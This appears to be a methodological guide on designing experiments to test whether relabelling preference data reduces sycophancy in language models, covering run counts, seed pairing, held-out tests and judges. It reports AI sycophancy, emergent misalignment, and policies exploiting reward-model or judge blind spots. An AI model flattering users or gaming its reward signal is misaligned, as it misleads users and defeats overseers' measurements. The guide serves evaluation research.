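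A budget also has to cover runs that crash or need restarting. The reinforcement-learning stage of *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) took 1,697 GPU-hours, or 2,472 including failed attempts. If the flattery group had 2,240 GPU-hours and lost the same share to failures, it could finish six complete runs instead of ten. The group should decide beforehand which failures justify a restart, so that it doesn't discard a run because of its flattery rate.

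### Pairing arms by seed

Using the same seeds in both arms costs nothing, but it reduces noise only if the arms' scores are positively correlated. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, expresses the benefit as an effective number of runs. If both arms have the same σ and their scores have a correlation of ρ, r paired runs are worth about

r / (1 − ρ)

independent runs. A correlation of 0.9 would make ten runs worth 100.

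Sharma found correlations that high in a simulated economy where a learning algorithm sets taxes. The algorithm could pay a universal basic income in only one of the two arms. Across 22 shared seeds, correlations between the arms ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. In one comparison, the paired 95% interval for the change in wealth inequality was −0.052 to −0.027, while the unpaired interval from the same 44 runs was −0.097 to 0.018. Sharma suggests that the seed largely determines which of a few tax regimes the algorithm settles on, and that adding a basic income only adjusts that regime.

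Language models may not behave this way. Training twice with the same seed and data can still produce different models. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) found that models pretrained from the same seed had a mean correlation of 0.844, compared with 0.814 for models from different seeds. Kwok and colleagues showed that post-training starts from a more stable network, but that network's stability varies by task.

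The correlation can even be negative. The GPT-2 experiment in *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* used the same five seeds for all four arms. In the published scores, the correlation is 0.55 between the amplified and control arms, but −0.97 between the amplified and attenuated arms. Seeds that responded strongly to one intervention also responded strongly to its opposite. As a result, the difference between the amplified and attenuated arms has a standard deviation of 0.12 across seeds, compared with about 0.09 if the arms had been independent, so an unpaired test would understate the uncertainty.

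Pairing also makes the estimate of σ less reliable, because n pairs provide only n differences. On average, pairing narrows the 95% interval only if ρ exceeds roughly 0.5 with three pairs, 0.3 with five or 0.1 with ten. The group should choose a paired or unpaired analysis before seeing the results, ideally using a correlation from earlier runs. Five pairs are too few to estimate ρ well, and the 95% interval around that 0.55 runs from about −0.6 to 0.96.

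### Resampling runs and prompts together

Sharing a trained starting model is a stronger form of pairing than sharing a seed number. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) pretrained BERT 25 times, then tested a data intervention by training each model further on text with randomly swapped gendered pronouns. They measured how closely each model's errors about people's occupations followed real gender differences in those jobs. This bias score ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7 among the original models. The extra training lowered it for most of them, and the average fell from 0.423 to 0.261.

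The test covered only 60 occupations, so the researchers needed to account for variation between test items as well as between models. Their method, the multi-bootstrap, resamples both. For the flattery experiment, the results form a table with a row for each run and a column for each prompt. The group draws rows and columns separately, at random with replacement, and calculates the difference in flattery between the arms. It repeats this perhaps 1,000 times and uses the spread of the differences to estimate the standard error. Both arms always use the same drawn prompts. They also use the same drawn seeds if the design is paired, and separate draws if it isn't. Where several policies share a reward model, the group resamples reward models and averages the results of the policies trained with each one.

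Sellam and colleagues also pretrained 25 models from scratch on the altered text. These models had an average bias score of 0.192, compared with 0.256 for the models that had only continued training on it. The p-value for the difference was 0.005 when they resampled only seeds, 0.053 when they resampled only occupations, and 0.132 when they resampled both. Researchers who resampled only seeds would have concluded that pretraining from scratch had a clear benefit.

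With few runs, the multi-bootstrap underestimates the run-to-run part of the standard error, by about 18% on average with three runs and 11% with five. A small group can still use it to find out how much the choice of prompts matters, but should base its estimate of run-to-run uncertainty on a t-test across runs.

### Making each run cheaper

Both arms can start from one supervised checkpoint, because the flattery group changes only the preference data. In *CantoneseLLM v2*, the stages before reinforcement learning took 327 GPU-hours, so reusing their output would save at most about 16% of a full run. The result then covers only that checkpoint. If the group has enough compute for three checkpoints, it should use each of them in both arms. Giving each arm its own single checkpoint would create the same confound as giving each arm its own single reward model.

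Adapters reduce memory use, which lets a group train on fewer GPUs. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) reports that GPT-2, trained on data with 40% of its labels flipped, reached 73.9% accuracy with adapters and 75.5% with full fine-tuning. Similar accuracy in one condition doesn't mean that σ_run or the effect on flattery would be similar, so the group should describe its result as one about adapter training.

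Changing the recipe can also reduce σ_run. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book, reports that storing weights in a four-bit format cut the standard deviation between seeds to about a third of what it was with 16-bit weights. The number of runs needed depends on σ², so the estimate for one claim fell from 56 runs to about seven. But Verma retracts an earlier claim that four-bit training gave equally good models, because that claim rested on one seed. A recipe with less variance between runs is useful only if the group is willing to make its claim about that recipe.

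Smaller models may save less compute than their size suggests, because their results can vary more between seeds. On hard programming problems, Zheng and colleagues measured standard deviations across seeds of about 0.7 to 1.0 points for their 7-billion-parameter policies and 0.5 or less for the 32-billion-parameter ones. If σ is twice as large, a group needs four times as many runs for the same precision. If compute is proportional to model size, four 7-billion-parameter runs use 88% as much as one 32-billion-parameter run. These σ values are rough because they come from three seeds per condition, and the effect of relabelling could also depend on model size. Small models are still useful for finding mistakes in the design before the group commits to larger runs.

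Best-of-n sampling saves the most compute because it needs no policy training. The group samples 16 responses to each of its 400 prompts from the starting model, grades all 6,400 for flattery once, and uses each reward model to select from the same set. At the GPU-hour figures above, ten reward models per arm would take 640 GPU-hours. If σ_RM is 3 points under this procedure, the standard error of the difference between arms is 1.3 points.

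With best-of-n, the group can measure whether relabelled reward models choose responses that are less flattering. Malik and colleagues found that benchmark scores correlated well with best-of-n results, but that the performance of policies after PPO depended on more than the reward model's accuracy. Reinforcement learning can also gradually make a rare kind of flattery common, while best-of-n can only choose among responses the starting model already produces. The group could use best-of-n to decide whether complete runs are worthwhile, and claim an effect on trained policies only on the evidence of complete runs.

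### Getting more from the same runs

Averaging several late checkpoints reduces fluctuations within a run but not lasting differences between runs. Suppose σ_run is 5 points, combining 4.6 points of lasting differences and 2 points of independent fluctuation between checkpoints. Averaging five checkpoints would reduce σ_run only to about 4.7 points. The only extra compute is for evaluation, but the group has to fix the checkpoints in advance, and the result describes an average over late training instead of the final model.

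Pooling σ across arms can help more. If the estimated σ is 4.4 points, its 95% interval is 2.3–27.7 points with one arm of three runs and 3.0–8.4 with four such arms pooled. The t-test threshold for comparing any two of those arms falls from 2.78 standard errors to 2.31. Pooling assumes that σ is equal in every arm. It would be risky for the two rewards tested by Mendi and Bent, because one had nearly four times the standard deviation of the other, although three runs of each are too few to establish that they really differ. The figures from Zheng and colleagues are also a reason not to pool across model sizes.

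Training at several doses of an intervention shows whether the effect grows with the dose. The flattery group could relabel none, a third, two-thirds or all of the doubtful pairs. A steady decline in flattery across the four doses would be harder to attribute to one bad run than a difference between two doses would be. But if the effect is linear, spreading 12 runs evenly over the four doses gives an estimate with a standard error about a third larger than splitting them evenly between the lowest and highest doses.

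Changing the data in opposite directions in the two arms can increase the effect instead. In the GPT-2 experiment, the amplified and attenuated arms differed by 1.16, compared with 0.70 between the amplified and control arms. With the same σ and independent seeds, detecting the larger difference would take slightly more than a third as many runs. The group could compare labels that penalise flattery with labels that reward it. This would test whether the labels can affect flattery, but it wouldn't measure how much the original labels contributed.

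Stopping early can save runs if the rule is fixed in advance. Testing at the 5% level after five runs per arm and again after ten would raise the false-alarm rate to about 8%. The group could instead test at the 1% level after five and at the 4% level after ten, which keeps the total at or below 5%. With a σ of 5 points and a true effect of 10, the group would stop at the first test nearly half the time and use about 7.6 runs per arm on average. A fixed design with only six runs per arm would have about 88% power, so the main benefit of the two-test plan is that the group can continue if the effect is smaller than expected.

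### Null and random-change arms

A null arm retrains the model on unchanged data. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, the researchers realised they had been comparing every intervention with zero, assuming without testing that repeating a recipe would repeat its score. They had relied on a sampling error of ±3.4 points, but the variation between reruns was roughly twice as large.

If the original arm has several runs, it already serves as a null arm. A group that has only an old released model should retrain it even if the weights are available, because the software may have changed since. Verma describes a result that seemed to depend on the seed but was caused by a changed software library. Alternating runs from the two arms, instead of finishing one first, also stops such a change from affecting only one arm.

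A random-change arm alters the same number of examples, chosen at random. If the group relabelled 5,000 of its 50,000 pairs, it would change 5,000 random pairs for this arm. The group can then make separate comparisons among the three arms.

| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Original runs with each other | Run-to-run variation on unchanged data |
| Random change with original | The effect of altering that many labels, whatever they concern |
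| Targeted change with random change | The effect of choosing labels about flattery |

If the group flips the random labels, the data become noisier. If labellers originally chose the better response 85% of the time, flipping 10% of the labels lowers this to 78% and cuts the reward margin from 1.73 to 1.27. The smaller margin acts like a stronger KL penalty, so it could change flattery for reasons that don't apply to careful relabelling. A better control is to send random pairs to the same labellers, with equally careful instructions, until they have changed 5,000 labels. If this lowers flattery as much as the targeted change did, the cause may be more consistent labelling in general.

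This arm also needs several runs, each with a new random selection. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* trained Llama 2 on a classification task with 40% of its labels flipped, using three additional seeds. One run lost no accuracy, one lost 11% and one collapsed. Any one of these runs alone would have misrepresented the effect of random changes.

A random selection can affect the result even without retraining. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) disabled randomly chosen attention heads (components that move information between tokens) as a control, then repeated the control with eight more random selections. In OLMo 1B, the results had a standard deviation of only 0.4 points, and the original selection was at the median. In Pythia 1B, the result depended mostly on the selection.

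### More seeds or more base models

All these designs can still use a single base model, in which case the claim applies only to that model. Suppose the true effect of relabelling varies between base models with a standard deviation of τ. If the group tests B base models with n runs per arm on each, its estimate of the average effect across base models has variance

τ²/B + 2σ²/(nB)

With 12 runs per arm on one base model and a σ of 5 points, the group would calculate a standard error of 2.0, which is correct for a claim about that model. If τ is 4 points, the standard error for a claim about base models in general is 4.5, but the group could not detect the difference from its results. Splitting the same runs among four base models reduces the standard error for the general claim to 2.9.

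But four effects give a poor estimate of how much effects vary, so the average would have to be about 3.2 standard errors from zero, or 9 points, to be significant. Available base models also aren't a random sample, since many share training data and methods. Each new one may also need its own hyperparameter tuning.

A small group will therefore usually do better to establish the effect on one base model, then repeat a smaller experiment on a model from another developer. The second experiment matters more if the behaviour comes mainly from pretraining. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* traces cognitive biases in language models to pretraining, and flattery could come from there too.

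### What 1, 3, 5 and 10 runs can support

The table assumes complete, independent runs and a σ of 5 points, including evaluation noise. In the row with one run per arm, σ has to come from earlier experiments. The other rows use a t-test, so the gap needed for significance depends on the group's own estimate of σ.

| Runs per arm | Typical gap needed for significance | True effect detected with 80% power |
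|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.9 points | 19.8 points |
| 3 | 11.3 points | 15.4 points |
| 5 | 7.3 points | 10.1 points |
| 10 | 4.7 points | 6.6 points |

One run per arm supports a claim about the two saved models, but it supports a claim about the recipe only if the gap between them is very large relative to a trustworthy estimate of σ from outside the experiment. *The learner who does not learn* makes no claim about small differences between its single runs, and it releases the trained adapters so that others can repeat the analysis. The flattery group could do both.

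Three runs per arm can establish a large effect or show that a recipe is unstable. Mendi and Bent's three runs per reward showed that a single run could give the wrong answer, though they couldn't show which reward was better. Verma's guide calls a 5-point gain from three seeds "suggestive" when σ is 5 points. That seems generous, because a true effect of that size would reach significance only about one time in six.

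With five runs per arm, the group has about an 80% chance of detecting a true 10-point effect on its chosen base model. The interval around its estimate of the average effect will typically extend about 7 points in each direction. A significant result would support the claim that relabelling reduces flattery, but would not establish whether the reduction is closer to 5 points or 15.

With ten runs per arm, the interval narrows to about 5 points in each direction, and a group can begin to see whether relabelling also changes the spread between runs. It still can't reliably detect an effect of 2 or 3 points. Verma estimates that this takes about 44 runs per arm for 3 points and 99 for 2, so a small group looking for effects that small would need a recipe or a measure with a much lower σ.

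## Which held-out tests a claim of a fixed behaviour needs

Suppose the flattery group completes ten runs per arm, and the relabelled runs consistently flatter less on its 400 prompts. The group still doesn't know what the models learned. They may have become less willing to flatter, or they may have learned to contradict any message that begins "I believe". Another ten runs would probably give the same result on the same prompts, whichever explanation is right. To tell the two apart, the group needs held-out tests, which are evaluations on prompts it did not use to train, tune or choose the models.

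### Equal validation scores, different behaviour

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs shared the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the final classifier. On new sentence pairs like those in the training data, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%.

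They then used the HANS test, which catches models that rely on shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. This fails on pairs such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". On such swaps, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% across runs, with a mean of 19% and a standard deviation of 17 points. Independent errors on individual questions could produce that much spread only if the test had about five questions. It has far more, so the runs themselves differ.

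The spread depended heavily on the type of sentence. Every run scored at least 93% in each of the three main categories on sentences where the shortcut gives the right answer. No run scored above 4% on passive sentences ("The senators were helped by the managers"), for which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. On a test where σ is 17 points, detecting a 10-point effect would take about 46 runs per arm, however stable the validation score was.

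Yang and Park's generative models are a recent counterpart. The models learned to calculate the angle between two lines joining pairs of cities. In each training question, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere, and the held-out questions mixed the two groups. Accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 0.07 to 0.50 across models. On new questions of the trained kind, the median model was right 89% of the time, and models that failed on mixed questions often did as well as those that succeeded. Pretraining loss didn't identify the models that did well on mixed questions either. Of the 278 models, 15 scored 0.30 or more on those questions, and two of these were among the 27 with the lowest loss, about as many as a random selection of 27 would include.

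*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes an even sharper split. Its small language models learned from sentences that fit two grammatical rules. On sentences where the rules disagree, the 80 seeds clustered near 0% and 100% for several mixtures of training data. Flattery could split across seeds in the same way if the relabelled preferences fit both "don't flatter" and "contradict opinions".

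### Six tests in order

The tests below are ordered from closest to the training data to furthest from it. The group should test the model from every run on all of them, and treat each run as one data point when comparing the arms.

| Test | Example | What passing permits the group to say |
|---|---|---|
| New prompts of the trained kind | Unseen political opinions, phrased as in the preference data | Relabelling reduces flattery on questions like the training questions |
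| New topics | Mistaken opinions about medicine or films | The reduction extends beyond the trained topics |
| New wording and format | The same opinion as a hint, a joke or a multiple-choice question | The reduction doesn't depend on one phrasing or layout |
| Longer conversations | A user who insists after the assistant disagrees | The reduction survives repeated pressure |
| Related behaviours | Praise for a weak essay | Relabelling reduces flattery in a broader sense than agreement with mistaken opinions |
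| Abilities that should not change | Accepting a valid correction, showing sympathy, solving mathematics problems | The reduction doesn't cost more than a stated amount of these abilities |

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, carried out most of this sequence on a fix that didn't involve retraining. In each of two models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, they used questions from two datasets to find 1,000 weights that seemed to support agreement with mistaken users, then set those weights to zero. Sycophancy fell on new questions from those datasets, on a third dataset, on new phrasings and under other kinds of pressure. That is good evidence that the fix didn't depend on the wording of the original examples.

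A flattery test also has to distinguish deferring to the user from not knowing the answer. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) uses 1,000 questions that every model in the study first answers correctly. The user then objects in one of 11 wordings of varying force, and a changed answer counts as flattery. This separates the two cleanly, but it leaves out questions on which a model is unsure, where flattery may be more common.

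Sensitivity to prompt wording can also be measured across reruns. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026), a study of safety training, measured how much a model's results depended on the prompt template. With three seeds per method, template sensitivity averaged 23.8 after ordinary fine-tuning and 11.9 after the proposed method, with standard deviations of 2.4 and 1.0. The gap is large enough that three runs per method establish it fairly well.

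Tests with longer conversations expose failures that single-reply tests miss. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to play a user who pushes for a preferred answer over five messages. Eight current assistants gave in or flattered the user in 26% to 64% of conversations. Of the failures the judge cited, 94% came after the first reply, compared with the 80% expected if failures were spread evenly across the five replies. A test with one reply per prompt would have missed nearly all of them. Longer tests are also noisier, because the simulated user reacts to what the assistant says. Repeating the conversations with the same assistants moved failure rates by 3 to 5 points.

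Related behaviours don't always change together. The pruning by Shapira and colleagues didn't consistently reduce overly positive feedback on users' work or excessive validation of their moral views. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) showed that models' internal activity could be altered to change their agreement with false claims without affecting their praise. If the flattery group found no change in praise, its fix could still be genuine, but the group would have to make a narrower claim. It should decide before testing which related behaviours its explanation predicts will change, so that it can't pick the ones that did afterwards.

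### What a fix can break

A model can flatter users less because it has become less likely to accept any suggestion. The pruned models were also less likely to accept correct answers from reliable sources. Shapira and colleagues saw the same link in models they hadn't altered. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of users' suggestions, and Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78%. For suggestions from sources described as trustworthy, the rates were 27% and 98%. Half of these suggestions were correct. A test that used only mistaken users would make Opus 5 look better and wouldn't measure how often it rejected correct suggestions.

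Reducing flattery can also make a model cold. When Pulipaka and colleagues instructed the assistants to prioritise accuracy, Gemini 3.8 Flash's flattery failures fell from 64.4% to 7.4%, but its failures to respond properly to the user's feelings rose from 5.5% to 41.8%. A prompt that also asked for warmth cut flattery failures to 24.9% without making the assistant colder. The researchers had tuned that prompt against their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere. Relabelling might avoid both side effects, but the group has to test for them.

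A model's general abilities can depend on when training stops. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics with three seeds. The model's TruthfulQA score fell from 94.4 to 49.8 by step 20, then recovered to 88.6 by step 160. The standard deviations across seeds at those steps were 1.8 and 0.6, so chance can't explain the dip. The flattery group should test abilities on the same checkpoints it uses to measure flattery.

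### How the choice of questions moves the result

The original study of emergent misalignment is best known for its results on eight questions. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, the researchers picked those questions after seeing the models' behaviour, and the models gave misaligned answers to them about 20% of the time. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%. The eight questions are enough to show that the behaviour exists, but the 48 give a better estimate of how common it is.

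Selection could be even more misleading in the flattery experiment. Suppose relabelling does nothing, and both models flatter on each prompt with a probability of 40%. The old model will flatter and the new one won't on about 96 of the 400 prompts, by chance. A paper that showed only eight of those prompts would report a fall in flattery from 100% to 0%.

Researchers can also introduce selection bias when they build a benchmark. Pulipaka and colleagues wrote two versions of each scenario, and when DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed on exactly one, they kept that version. They later evaluated the same model, so its 42.3% failure rate is probably higher than it would be on unselected scenarios. This bias matters less when comparing two arms on the same prompts, but it can still distort the effect size.

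### What one overall score hides

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, built a benchmark called EMERGE, which measures eight kinds of misbehaviour separately, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets each, which gave 104 fine-tuned models, and removed test questions on the subject of the training data. A model trained on insecure code, for example, doesn't face requests for malware. For each behaviour they calculated

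shift = (rate after fine-tuning − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

so a rise from 50% to 60% is a shift of 0.2.

The single rate from the eight well-known questions had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the average shift across behaviours, but it was a poor indicator of which behaviours had changed. Among 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical single rates, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. Training on insecure code produced a single rate of zero on average, even though discrimination had shifted by 0.18.

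The median of the largest difference within a pair was 0.28, four times what resampling the test questions produced. Some of this difference may be run-to-run variation, because each combination of model and dataset had only one seed.

Domingues and colleagues also flag any model whose misbehaviour rises while its general ability falls by more than 5 percentage points. Ministral-3-14B had the largest average shift and lost 6.7 points of ability, so some of its apparent misalignment may be incompetence. The opposite error is possible in the flattery group, where a model that has become incoherent may stop agreeing with users without becoming more honest.

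### Surface features of the training data

A behaviour can change because of something in the new data other than the intended content. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The first round of risky advice made the model broadly misaligned. Just 40 examples of safe advice seemed to reverse this, and the model stayed aligned through the second round of risky advice.

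The safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the second round of risky advice made the model misaligned again. The paper is inconsistent about what else changed. According to the abstract, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, but the main results still show recovery soon after the switch to safe advice, with the emphasis on the loss of lasting resistance. The experiments cover only one base model and eight test questions, but they show how a difference in length could be mistaken for a durable fix.

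Relabelling can create the same problem. If candid replies in the preference data are longer than flattering ones, the relabelled data rewards length as well as candour. The group should measure the average length gap between preferred and rejected responses before and after relabelling. If the gap changes, it could train another arm in which relabelling leaves the gap unchanged.

### Prompts as a sample

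A test stands in for a larger population of prompts, and its size can be misleading. Suppose the 400 prompts cover 20 topics with 20 prompts each, and the effects of relabelling on two prompts about the same topic have a correlation of 0.1. The number of independent prompts with the same information is

400 / (1 + 19 × 0.1) ≈ 138

Doubling the number of prompts per topic raises this only to about 163, while doubling the number of topics raises it to 276. For a claim about new topics, the group should therefore add topics before prompts.

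The error bars should reflect this grouping too. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) resamples both seeds and test cases, as the multi-bootstrap does, and keeps the four responses to each case together as a block.

### Many tests and repeated use

If a group runs 20 independent tests at the 5% level and nothing has changed, it has a 64% chance of at least one significant result. Dividing the threshold by 20 keeps that chance below 5% but makes real effects harder to detect.

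A better option is for the group to fix the order of the tests in advance, run each at the 5% level and stop at the first failure. It can then make a false claim only if it gets a false positive at the first step where the claimed effect is absent. The chance of that is at most 5%, so no further correction is necessary. The drawback is that one noisy test near the start can block every later claim. If five effects are all real and each test has 80% power, the group passes all five tests only 33% of the time when the results are independent. The true chance is probably higher, because every test uses the same runs and the results would usually be correlated.

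Reusing a test also weakens it, through the same bias as picking the best of several runs. If the group used its 400 prompts to choose among ten equally good relabelling rules, independent evaluation noise alone would make the winner look about 3.7 points better than it is. The group should develop its method on one set of prompts and not look at a second set until it has fixed the recipe, the measure and the analysis.

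### Showing that nothing else got worse

A noisy test with few runs will usually give a non-significant result even if an ability has declined, yet researchers often treat such a result as evidence that the ability survived. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) reports only minor losses in coding, mathematics and general knowledge, but readers also need to know how large a loss the data could rule out.

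An equivalence test turns the question round. The group first chooses a margin, the largest change it would consider harmless, and then tests whether it can reject any change larger than that. If only a decline would matter, it calculates

largest plausible decline = observed decline + t × s√(2/n)

where s is the standard deviation across runs, n is the number of runs per arm and t is the one-sided 95% threshold. The group can claim "no harm" if the result is below the margin. For something that shouldn't move in either direction, such as how often the assistant agrees with users who are right, the 90% interval has to lie entirely within the margin on both sides.

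The mathematics runs in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* give realistic values of s. At the last checkpoint, the standard deviation was 1.6 points on IFEval, a test of following instructions, and 0.4 on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. With three such runs per arm and identical averages, a group could rule out a decline of more than 2.8 points on IFEval and 0.7 on MMLU-Pro. To have an 80% chance of ruling out a 2-point decline on IFEval if there was no real decline, it would need about nine runs per arm. A claim that several abilities all survived requires every test to pass, so the individual tests don't need a stricter threshold.

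### An independent scorer

The model that grades the tests should not be the reward model used in training. Reinforcement learning pushes the policy towards outputs that the reward model overrates, and a grader with the same errors will overrate the same outputs.

Suppose the reward model can't detect subtle flattery. On the original data, the policy flatters openly in 35% of replies and subtly in 5%. After relabelling, it flatters openly in 25% and subtly in 15%. The true rate is 40% in both arms, but a judge that also misses subtle flattery would record a fall from 35% to 25%. Every rerun would repeat this error, so more runs would make the group more confident in a false improvement.

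The judge should come from a different model family than the model it grades, because a judge trained separately on the same base model can still inherit the same biases. It also shouldn't have been trained on the same preference labels. If a language model did the relabelling, a different model should grade the results.

Domingues and colleagues use two judges from different developers, calculate the shift separately for each and average the two. Reporting both shifts also shows whether the conclusion depends on the judge. A judge that repeats its own scores isn't necessarily accurate. In the emergent misalignment study by Schreiber and Goldstein, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same score 94% of the time when it regraded the same completions, but it agreed only moderately with GPT-4.1-mini.

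Human labels provide a better check. Pulipaka and colleagues used a judge that agreed with people on new conversations slightly more than people agreed with each other, but they advise against using it as a reward model because a policy could learn to score well under the judge's interpretation of the rules without behaving better. A judge that agrees with people on ordinary responses may still disagree with them on responses that training has optimised against it. When people check a sample from both arms, they shouldn't know which arm each response came from.

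### More tests or more runs

Adding tests takes much less compute than adding runs. Another complete run of the 8-billion-parameter pipeline takes 224 GPU-hours. Six tests with 400 prompts each need 2,400 responses per run, which a model of that size can probably generate in one or two GPU-hours. Long conversations take more GPU time, and writing good prompts and checking the judge by hand may be the largest part of the work.

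But a run that does well by chance on one test tends to do well on the others too. Suppose σ_run is 5 points on each of six tests, and a run's chance deviations have a correlation of 0.8 between tests. With one run per arm, run-to-run variation gives the difference between arms a standard error of 7.1 points on a single test. Averaging all six tests reduces it only to 6.5, while using five runs per arm reduces it to 3.2 on a single test. One of the better BERT models in the experiment by McCoy and colleagues would keep doing well on new subject-object swaps, even though the average run got 81% of them wrong. A group with five runs per arm should therefore use every test on all of them instead of choosing one run for detailed study.
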